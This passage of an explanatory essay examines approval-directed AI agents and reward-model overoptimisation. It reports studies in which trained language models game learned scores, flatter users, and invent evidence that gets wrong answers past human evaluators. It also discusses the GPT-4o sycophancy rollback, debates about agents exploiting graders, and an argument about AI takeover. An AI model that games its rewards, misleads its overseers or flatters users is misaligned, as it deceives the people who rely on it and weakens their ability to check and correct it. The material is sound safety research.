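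The test would need many runs, since an agent might learn the hack in only some of them. If none of thirty independent runs produced a hacking agent, the true rate would be unlikely to exceed about one in ten.

The predictor's errors should vary in kind as well as size. Random noise is the easiest case. Harder cases include a predictor that overrates moving boxes towards the camera, or one that was never trained on positions where the camera is blocked. The predictor should learn from the ratings of an overseer who judges individual moves, without labels that reveal the hack. Researchers could then test whether the predictor's accuracy on ordinary test data helps predict misbehaviour by the agent.

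Success in Camera Dropbox wouldn't show that MONA works outside environments built to produce hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, but ordinary training didn't lead to stable collusion, so MONA had nothing to prevent. Lindner told Filan that a realistic demonstration was the follow-up he most wanted to see. The team had started with more complex tasks, but the language models of the time were too weak for reinforcement learning to get started on them.

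Filan suggested a separate test, using the board game Go, of how much ability an agent loses when approval is imperfect. Researchers could train a program with MONA and take its approval from a model that judges positions about as well as a strong amateur. Go has an exact score, so they could measure how far the program surpassed its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues expected a program trained with MONA to miss some brilliant moves, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled experts at first. Filan replied that Lee and the commentators had taken the move seriously once they saw it. An overseer may be able to approve of a good move that it could not have invented, and the Go experiment would show how much that helps when the overseer's judgement is far from perfect.

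## How do language models behave when optimised hard against learned approval?

Much of the evidence about optimising a learned model of human ratings comes from language models that answer one prompt at a time. The language model writes an answer, a predictor scores it, and the episode ends. If we treat the whole answer as one action, a language model that chooses the highest-scoring answer acts as an approval-directed agent would. No later ratings depend on the answer, so long-term planning can't explain any drop in quality under hard optimisation.

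Engineers optimise in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers from an unchanged model and keep the one with the highest score, as Arthur picks from a list of n actions. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, and reinforcement learning credits the early words for the final score. Someone who counts each word as an action could therefore call this planning. Best-of-n sampling avoids that ambiguity because it compares only finished answers.

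### Measuring overoptimisation with a stand-in for people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how answer quality changes as optimisation increases. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a predictor with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained smaller predictors, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised language models against them. The gold score serves as both considered approval, A, and given ratings, H, so the experiment covers only the smaller predictors' failure to match their training labels.

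With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the predicted score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the predictor. A larger β makes the peak lower and earlier. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. In the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Beyond the zero point, the model is worse than it was before any optimisation, and in both formulas the gain keeps falling without limit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted their results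 for n up to 60,000.

Larger predictors had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but predictors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons brought an improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. There was weak evidence that predictors with the same error on held-out labels withstood optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. If so, an ordinary accuracy test is more informative than the worst cases suggest, at least when the labels are right.

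Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because it would only slow the rise. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a predictor may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments with the same kind of set-up, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

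A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either, because it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate predictor. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

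### How much optimisation the data can support

A predictor trained on less data can support less optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much can be gained. They imagine a large pool of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. Someone compares M pairs of answers before knowing the prompt. The system then picks a relevant answer, using a policy that may diverge from the starting policy by at most K nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. However the system uses the comparisons, its expected gain over the starting policy is at most

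σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

This is the smaller of two limits, which have different explanations:

- **Optimisation:** The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its answers are average. A divergence of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of eᴷ answers, and the best of that many normal draws is about σ√(2K) above the mean. The proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The lowest value of that expression is σ√(2K).
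- **Data:** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Any other answer is worth the average as far as the data show. The system therefore can't expect to beat the best of those 2pM answers, and the best of them is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean on average.

With p = 0.01, the data limit gives the following values. The last column shows the n at which best-of-n sampling would use the whole budget.

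| Comparisons | Highest possible gain | Useful KL budget | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 4.45σ | 9.9 nats | About 54,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.26σ | 5.3 nats | About 550 |
| 100 | 1.48σ | 1.1 nats | About 7 |

Losing 99% of a million comparisons lowers the ceiling by only 27%. But the engineers may have to choose from about 550 answers instead of 54,000 to get the most from the remaining data without overoptimising. They can't calculate the right budget for a real system, because p is a simplified measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The formula is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works, since each hundredfold cut in data lowers the budget by about 4.6 nats, as long as 2pM stays well above 1.

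The ceiling may also be unattainable. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that comes within a factor of about √2 of it when K and the amount of data are both large. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and use the resulting ranking. Their guarantee holds only if p√(2M) is at least 4, which means at least 80,000 comparisons when p = 0.01. With 10,000, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the real gain could be well below 3.26σ.

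The theorem also doesn't limit how badly a system can do if it exceeds the useful budget. The predictor in the proof scores each answer by its expected reward given the data, so its predictions are right on average even for the answers it ranks highest. Optimising harder against such a predictor can't lower the expected true reward, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee a predictor with this property.

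To test the effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to compare 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained predictors with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest average gold score.

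This peak rose with √(log M), as the theory predicts. For the smallest predictor, a √(log M) fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(log M) fit explained 97.2% for the largest predictor, and about 95% to 96% in tests where random noise changed a third of the labels. Results were similar when the researchers gave more weight to answers with higher predicted scores, which approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

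The slow decline with less data is better established than the exact formula. For the smallest predictor, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), and slightly better with noisy labels. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, and their smallest dataset covered only two, so part of the effect may come from the variety of prompts. They didn't use human ratings or train a policy by reinforcement learning.

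These results describe performance at the best n, which the researchers found by checking the gold scores. Engineers who saw only predicted approval wouldn't know which n was best.

### When the optimisation stays the same

The best-of-n formula shows how much depends on adjusting the optimisation. To illustrate with invented values, suppose α is 1 and β rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and then 0.6 as the predictor gets worse.

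| β | Best n | Gain at the best n | Gain at n = 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | About 12 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.6 | About 4 | 0.42 | −1.25 |

When the predictor gets worse and β rises, engineers who reduce n keep a smaller but positive gain. If they leave n at 1,400, the gain disappears when β doubles, and at three times the original β the system does worse than an unoptimised model.

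In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report training runs that continued past the peak. They trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and science questions, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the models' answers to separate benchmark questions. Because GPT-4o mini was following written criteria, this tests a learned judge but not one trained specifically to predict human ratings.

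The score that the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter model on the medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising, to 72%. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. A judge that was too generous by a constant amount wouldn't produce this divergence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's own errors might have changed as the answers did, but the criteria that GPT-4o mini wrongly credited suggested that the answers took shortcuts.

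*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a model was trained to answer legal questions. After training, its accuracy on 320 held-out questions was 43 percentage points lower. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. During training, the reward had almost no correlation with accuracy.

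Accuracy fell early in training, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 on a smaller set of 84 questions, with a logged KL divergence of only about 0.007. If that figure is an average per word or word fragment, as is common in training logs, the divergence over a whole answer would be much larger. Even so, a small logged value didn't mean that the model was still safe to use.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points to work in which optimising an imperfect score can produce steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery, rather than a rise followed by a fall. In one case it describes, changing a prompt raised a model's score for explaining its decisions from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new explanations copied the expected wording, but the model was no more precise at finding defects.

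Retraining the predictor during optimisation should help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a reinforcement learning run into k stages, with fresh training data for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. But *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that the benefit could be short-lived when the predictor learned only from an expert model's numerical scores. Each update made the predictor agree with the expert again, but the policy overoptimised again within 200 more training steps. A predictor that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust.

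It is unclear whether more capable models will overoptimise more. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that they will, because stronger models are better at finding behaviour that satisfies the evaluator without doing the task. But in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the runs by Yang and colleagues, the average science benchmark score late in training was below its peak by 15.9 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 21.6 for the 4-billion and 17.1 for the 8-billion. None of these models was nearly as capable as the best models of 2026, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might stop working for models able to manipulate the predictor deliberately.

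### Wrong answers that look right

If people give high ratings to bad answers, a perfect predictor of their ratings will reward those answers too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the ratings have this kind of error. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers could check correctness automatically, and they paid people to judge the same outputs, with a limit of 3 minutes per question and 10 minutes per program.

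For the questions, the researchers trained the model against two predictors of human judgement. One had learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a predictor, so the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two simple tests. This reward matched the human evaluators' judgements almost as closely as those judgements matched each other.

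| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases aren't due to a different mix of problems. The evaluators didn't seem to make less effort. They used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

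The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers. It invented or selected evidence that evaluators found convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the incorrect programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed training signal caused the problem.

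In this experiment, considered approval, A, barely changed, because the model was about as accurate after training as before. But people became worse at noticing its mistakes. Detection software didn't reliably help. A method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than guessing on these models.

The experiment used models with 7 billion parameters, two kinds of task and evaluators who had little time. It shows that ordinary training can teach a model to exploit hurried judgement, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with careful overseers. An overseer who spent an afternoon on each answer might catch most of the invented evidence.

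### How a small preference for agreement grows

People may also prefer answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when optimisation makes this tendency stronger.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 20% of the time. The predictor scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher than every correction. As in Gans's model, training with a KL penalty weights each answer by exp(score/λ), and a smaller λ means harder optimisation. The model agrees 40% of the time with λ = 0.5 and 93% of the time with λ = 0.125. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the ranking, so even if the gap were 0.01, the best of 10 answers would agree with the user 89% of the time.

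The effect can also change direction as optimisation gets harder. Suppose corrections all score 0.5, while 1% of agreeing answers score 3 and the rest score 0, so agreeing answers score much lower on average. Mild optimisation, with λ = 1, reduces agreement from 20% to about 15%. Harder optimisation, with λ = 0.25, raises it to 98% because it strongly favours the few agreeing answers that score 3. Someone who tested only after mild optimisation would therefore think the predictor reduces sycophancy.

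Shapira and colleagues proved that optimisation increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(score/λ) than corrections. If the original model never agrees with the false belief, optimisation has no agreement to amplify. In their experiments, predictors often favoured agreement, and this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration.

### The GPT-4o update

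OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, but had to withdraw it because of sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, in training, the model responds to a prompt, several reward signals are used to rate the response, and highly rated responses are made more likely.

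The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes involving memory and more recent data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish tests of each change on its own, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

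Before release, the update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. The user trial measured given ratings, H, so a flattering model would have done well in it if users preferred flattery.

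OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users may have acted on bad advice in the meantime. But the faulty ratings didn't lead to permanent loss of control, because OpenAI could still replace the model within days.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Rewarding a reply for the ratings the user gave weeks later would bring back the incentive to influence those ratings. An approval-directed version would instead ask an overseer to judge, when rating the reply, whether it was likely to serve the user well in the long run.

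## Does searching for the highest-rated action mean searching for the predictor's mistakes?

When engineers optimise a language model hard against a learned score, it tends to produce answers that score higher than they should, even though nobody asks it to look for mistakes in the scoring. An approval-directed agent also searches for high scores. Researchers disagree about whether this search makes the predictor's errors dangerous, and Turner has argued both sides.

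### The case for graceful failure

In the Arbital essay, Christiano imagines that Hugh feels apathetic and rates proposed actions only superficially. He expects Arthur to become lackadaisical rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. He also expects Hugh to notice the poor work soon, unless Hugh had approved of actions that hid it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the problem, because its users might otherwise correct the goal. Christiano thinks an approval-directed agent would probably also cope if it had the right overseer but reasoned about him incorrectly, which is the case closest to a faulty predictor.

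Hugh might also misjudge how intelligent Arthur is. Christiano says that if Arthur is smarter than Hugh expected, the only problem is that Arthur can't use all of its intelligence, because Hugh wouldn't see the merit of its best plans. Christiano considers this serious, but expects people to fix it by trial and error without any surprising failures.

In a later essay, Christiano argued that even a crude predictor should avoid the worst outcomes, because even a very rough model of people would predict that Hugh wouldn't approve of being killed. A predictor that was wrong about many of Hugh's preferences would still lead Arthur to ask Hugh what to do and not to manipulate him, and Hugh's answers would help to correct the remaining errors. Christiano concluded that designers don't have to find exactly the right interpretation of Hugh's preferences, because a wide range of interpretations around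 it would be good enough.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a predictor might learn the wrong general rule. For example, it might learn that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, but get the quantity slightly wrong. It would then predict that people would approve of killing the users, because that maximises the quantity it learned. Christiano replied that people would find this prediction comically bad, and that the question was how hard it would be for a learning system to detect that it was bad, or at least uncertain.

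Another commenter, Ryan Carey, raised a problem that I think is harder to answer.

The crater argument works if Arthur's actions resemble the ones people normally take, because most actions close to a good one are also good. An agent that searches for the highest-rated action may choose one far from anything people normally do. The predictor can also be right about Hugh's values but wrong about what an action would do. Suppose Arthur wants to clear Hugh's drains. The predictor gives 0 to killing Hugh but 0.97 to mixing two cleaning products, because none of the ratings it was trained on mention the deadly gas they would give off.

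Turner's 2019 defence of approval-directed agents was about policies rather than single actions. A policy that works against people usually has to pursue intermediate goals, such as gaining resources, over many steps. Turner thought that maximising a signal reliably produces such policies and that they are extremely unlikely to arise otherwise. Arthur, an approval-directed agent, takes the action its predictor rates highest at each step, so Turner expected the predictor's errors to reduce performance without adding up to a hostile plan.

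If the predictor's errors are unrelated, they probably won't combine to produce a long harmful plan. Suppose Arthur could seize Hugh's accounts only by taking 20 particular steps, and the predictor wrongly ranks each one highest 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10⁴⁰. But if the predictor overrates any action that gives Arthur more access to the accounts, it could get all 20 steps wrong for the same reason.

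### Turner's later argument

In 2022 Turner published two essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, arguing against AI systems that combine an actor with a grader. The actor proposes plans, the grader scores them, and the actor's only motivation is to get a high score. Turner argued that such an actor looks for inputs that fool the grader, whatever the grader is supposed to measure.

He illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could make him care about doing those things, or about choosing plans that she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. At first both versions of the boy study. Then the second one notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her gives slightly higher marks to plans that keep him near the teacher. When he is much smarter, he discovers that the model rates a plan to draw strange symbols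 on a blackboard and tilt his head at 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9. He has no reason to prefer studying, because he never cared about it.

The boy consults a model of his mother in his own head, as Arthur consults its predictor, so he doesn't have to tamper with her. Turner was objecting to an agent that, once trained, decides what to do by finding whatever the grader rates highest, not to the use of a grader in training.

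Turner said this ruled out approval-directed agents over a rich action space. He acknowledged that these agents search over single actions, which are far fewer than plans, and he expected the problem to be fairly mild when the set of actions is small. But if an action could be something like a three-paragraph description in English, he thought a smart approval-directed agent would find and exploit seriously misleading descriptions. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the grader was moderately smarter than the actor.

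The main text of these essays doesn't discuss Turner's 2019 comments or explain why he changed his mind. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one is about hostile plans that extend over many steps and the later one is about a single choice. Arthur could have no long-term plan and still pick a disastrous action today because the predictor overrates it. But Turner's earlier contrast between following a predictor and maximising a signal doesn't hold within a single step, because taking the top-rated action maximises predicted approval by definition.

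### Would an agent with its own values do better?

Turner's alternative was to give an AI the right values directly, as the mother does with the first version of her son. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this has a similar risk, because almost every proposal selects plans using information from people about what is good. If that process goes slightly wrong, it selects plans that aim at something slightly different. The mother might produce a boy who values difficult work for its own sake, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and his grades get worse. Engineers who want an AI to make diamonds might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the AI for producing the pictures, and teach it to value them.

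Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, because an agent doesn't try to fool its own values. Someone who wants diamonds tries to avoid buying fakes, whereas an agent that wants high evaluations of diamonds will accept a fake that the grader overrates. Shah responded that the grader doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its mistakes. He added that designers could let the grader examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

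Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that nobody updates, that can't take account of how sketchy a plan seems, and that face an enormous number of options. He also argued that giving the AI its own values hides the conflict without removing it. If the AI's concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the AI may find an edge case that it considers a clever way to make diamonds but that the programmer would reject.

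After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed much of their disagreement to unclear writing. In December 2022 he added a clarification that his argument applies when the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimises. It applies to someone whose only aim in life is to find the plan that he would rate as most fun, but not to someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun.

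Arthur is hard to classify because it compares some options and picks the best, like the man with five ideas, but it compares them only on predicted approval. Shah couldn't find a definition that included approval-directed agents and excluded Turner's own example of a safer design, a program that repeatedly proposes changes to a plan and keeps those it predicts will lead to more diamonds.

Turner replied that the agents differ partly in where their proposals come from. An agent that has been rewarded for diamonds learns to think of plans about diamonds, while one that has been rewarded for high evaluations learns to think of plans such as studying the evaluator's code. Shah accepted that the proposals would differ, but pointed out that the argument for safety then depends on the training history, which Turner's comparison of the finished agents had left out. Shah's reply is strong, and it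 also means that calling an agent "approval-directed" doesn't settle how hard it searches for errors, because the term describes how the agent chooses between options, not how it comes up with them.

### Ten next steps and every possible program

Suppose first that Arthur has ten ordinary next steps to choose from, such as replying to the landlord, calling a plumber or asking Hugh what he wants. Some of the predicted ratings will be too high, and the highest is especially likely to be. But if the list is fixed, engineers can ask Hugh about every item. If no item is harmful, the worst result is a poor choice. Christiano described a similar case, a function he had written to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. The program could then use the model's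 prediction, or prompt him for more examples when the prediction was uncertain.

Now suppose Arthur can run any program of a thousand lines. With 40 characters to a line and 95 possible characters, there are about 10⁷⁹⁰⁰⁰ such programs. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would mistakenly get a very high rating from the predictor, that would be about 10⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰ programs. People could never rate more than a tiny share of them. An agent that somehow found the highest-rated program would therefore depend on the predictor being accurate about programs unlike any that people had rated.

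Capping ratings at 1 wouldn't necessarily help. Turner accepted that many good programs might then get the top rating, but he expected many bad ones to get it too. In that case, the ratings would give Arthur no reason to prefer the good ones.

But an action can fool the predictor without harming Hugh. The boy's symbols on the blackboard are useless but harmless, and the top-rated program might do nothing at all and owe its rating to a strange comment in line 12. One participant in the discussion objected that the chance of fooling a grader inside the agent's head seemed unrelated to whether the resulting action was dangerous, or to how open-ended the task was. Turner replied that open-ended tasks offer more ways to mislead a judge. It is probably much harder to manipulate someone emotionally with a position in a video game than with a real situation that plays on their insecurities. This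 answers the point about open-endedness, but it doesn't show that the misleading actions would usually be harmful.

A real agent couldn't examine all 10⁷⁹⁰⁰⁰ programs. It would use some procedure to generate a few candidates, and people seem to do something similar. Turner said that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the work goes into thinking of them. Shah replied that three plans aren't automatically safer than a million, because they aren't random, so someone still has to ask what process selected them.

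How an action is chosen can make a big difference. One commenter imagined using GPT-3, an early large language model, to write an essay of 600 tokens (words or parts of words) praising a company. The commenter expected that sampling from the model with a suitable prompt would give a reasonable essay, while searching for the text with the best score would give something like "good good good" for 600 tokens. Unlike the search, sampling stays close to what people write.

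A generator trained on predicted approval has already learned some of the predictor's errors. This training can be as selective as picking the highest-rated of tens of thousands of answers. If Arthur then picks the highest-rated of ten candidates from this generator, its choice reflects far more selection than picking one answer from ten normally would.

A short list also gives less protection when an agent makes many choices. Suppose the predictor doesn't influence the generator, and one in a million of the generator's proposals is both harmful and rated above everything else. An agent that compares ten proposals has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking a harmful one. If it makes a thousand choices a day, it has about a 97% chance of taking at least one harmful action in a year. An exhaustive search would find a harmful action on the first day, so the short list gives Hugh more time, in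 which he might notice a less serious error and correct it.

Arthur could also build its program from small choices. If it writes one line at a time and picks each line from ten candidates, it makes only 10,000 predictions and never compares finished programs. In a discussion of Christiano's essay, a commenter worried that Arthur would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashed Hugh into approving. Someone replied that this requires searching over whole sequences, while searching over individual actions finds only individual actions that win his approval.

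The finished program could still be bad. If Arthur picks a wrong line 0.1% of the time, a thousand-line program has a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong line. Most of these mistakes would presumably be ordinary bugs. Hugh would also find it harder to judge a single line by itself than to judge what the whole program does. Rating smaller actions may therefore reduce the search for the predictor's errors while making each rating less informative.

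### Does predicting approval require a goal?

Even if Arthur chooses its actions one step at a time, its predictor might still search in a goal-directed way. To predict what Hugh would think of a bridge, Arthur has to decide what to calculate, which facts to look up and when to stop. The obvious approach is to do whatever will make the prediction most accurate, and Arthur would then be pursuing accuracy as a goal. Christiano thought the most important question for follow-up research was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without this kind of goal-directed behaviour inside it.

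He answered that Arthur's internal steps could be approval-directed too. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to do so highly. If Hugh's ratings were coherent, a series of internal steps he approved of would produce behaviour he approved of.

Christiano also saw this as a defence against the search for errors, eight years before Turner's essays. An agent that simply maximised Hugh's approval might find actions that he overrates because he doesn't understand them. But Hugh wouldn't approve of a calculation designed to find such actions, so an internally approval-directed Arthur wouldn't perform it.

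Arthur can't check everything against Hugh's approval, because working out whether Hugh would approve also takes calculation. Christiano accepted that at some level a program carries out its next instruction or follows a simple rule of thumb. He pointed out that the same is true of goal-directed systems, whose lowest-level operations don't involve reasoning about the goal. Designers would choose or train these rules so that together they produced behaviour Hugh approved of.

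Critics found this too vague. *Possibility of act-based agents*, by IssaRice, collects several doubts, including one about the mathematics. If Arthur avoids maximising because Hugh disapproves of it, someone has to specify what Arthur does instead, and that might turn out to be another form of maximisation with the same problems. A reader of Christiano's essay objected that the errors in Hugh's ratings would just move down a level.

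Christiano's proposal replaces one choice from an enormous set with many choices from small ones. These smaller choices would still favour options the predictor overrates, but the selection for large errors should be weaker. An option like "Think of three more ways to phrase this letter" is also more familiar than an arbitrary thousand-line program, and Hugh can rate it more reliably. But the predictor has to be right about a vast number of internal decisions, many of them unlike anything people normally judge, and nobody in this debate offered an experiment showing that it could be.

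Learned systems make the proposal harder to carry out, because engineers don't choose a neural network's internal steps. Christiano's original essay was pessimistic about finding an approval-directed agent by searching through possible agents and testing their behaviour, because the designers wouldn't control how the agent worked inside. He later added a note saying he had changed his mind and thought powerful searches of this kind, including gradually adjusting a network's parameters, could probably produce approval-directed agents. He wanted either to show how or to understand exactly what stood in the way.

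Yudkowsky had made a more alarming argument about prediction in 2008. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reconstruct it in five steps:

- To imitate a person, a system has to predict what that person would do.
- Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to pay attention to and think about.
- Those decisions need a goal, which is to make the prediction accurate.
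- The best way to achieve most goals is to take control of humanity first and use all available resources.
- The part of the system that directs attention will realise this and do it.

Cohen and Hutter reject the last two steps. They argue that a takeover would be of little use for accurate prediction, which is a short-term goal. More importantly, they doubt that the attention-directing part would learn that its choices can affect the outside world. It could model those choices as affecting only the calculation that produces the prediction, or it could use a more complicated model in which they also affect a physical computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. Both models fit the system's experience equally well before any takeover, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects until it finishes. A good learner should therefore favour the simpler model.

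Cohen and Hutter argue that a system that predicts people has to be more complicated to choose between options, even if it already has a detailed model of Earth that includes the computer. That model covers only what the computer actually does. To choose, the system also has to know what would happen if the computer did something else.

Their argument supports Christiano's hope that a predictor can be intelligent without being dangerous, but it doesn't fully apply to Arthur. They defend systems that imitate people, partly because no human has ever taken control of humanity, so a takeover would be a very poor imitation of human behaviour. Arthur instead takes the action with the highest predicted rating, which may be something no person has ever done.

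The argument about the two models is also stronger for a predictor trained on a fixed set of old ratings. If Hugh keeps entering new ratings after seeing what Arthur does, each prediction can affect the rating later used to test it. The training data would then contain evidence that the predictor's outputs change the world, and the simple model would fit less well. This weakens the claim that nothing in training would lead the predictor to learn about its outside effects, though it doesn't make a takeover likely.

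### Pride as an example of approval-direction

Byrnes returned to the subject in 2026 in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's programme for building approval-directed agents by training successive AI systems with the help of earlier ones. Byrnes doesn't think IDA would produce very powerful AI, but he thinks its idea of approval-direction may be worth keeping.

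His evidence is human pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex has come to take pride in being honest. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines what Hugh would think of it now, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. The plan therefore seems bad to Alex, even if he is sure he would get away with it.

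If Byrnes is right about the psychology, approval-direction is compatible with general intelligence, because some people already act on it. The example doesn't show that approval-direction is reliable. Byrnes acknowledges that other motives can outweigh pride, so Alex might deceive Hugh anyway. He also notes that Alex acts on his beliefs about Hugh, which may be false. Alex has a learned predictor too, and if he wrongly thinks that Hugh admires ruthlessness, he may take pride in being ruthless.

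Byrnes also describes a limit on what such an agent could achieve. An AI working on advanced nanotechnology might consider an idea that depends on concepts its overseer has never heard of, and a model of the present overseer couldn't evaluate that idea. One commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated overseer could understand. New concepts usually build on older ones, so the AI might be able to explain them one step at a time, and the overseer could reject any idea the AI failed to explain.

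Another commenter asked how Byrnes would keep imagined approval accurate. People can take pride in living up to a fictional character or a long-dead religious figure, who can't tell them when they get it wrong. If the imagined judgement drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. Byrnes replied that he wasn't proposing to copy pride into an AI and had no plan for making one safe. He wanted to understand how a brain can produce this kind of motivation, hoping engineers could use what he learned to build something different.

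## When does a bad predictor lead to catastrophe rather than poor performance?

Arthur can fail Hugh by achieving nothing or by ruining what Hugh already has, and distance from the best possible result barely distinguishes the two. Suppose a player has spent months building a city in the computer game Minecraft and then brings in an AI agent to help. The city would be worth 100 without the agent, and the best city an agent could build would be worth 1,000. An agent that does nothing falls 900 short of the best result, and one that flattens the city falls 1,000 short.

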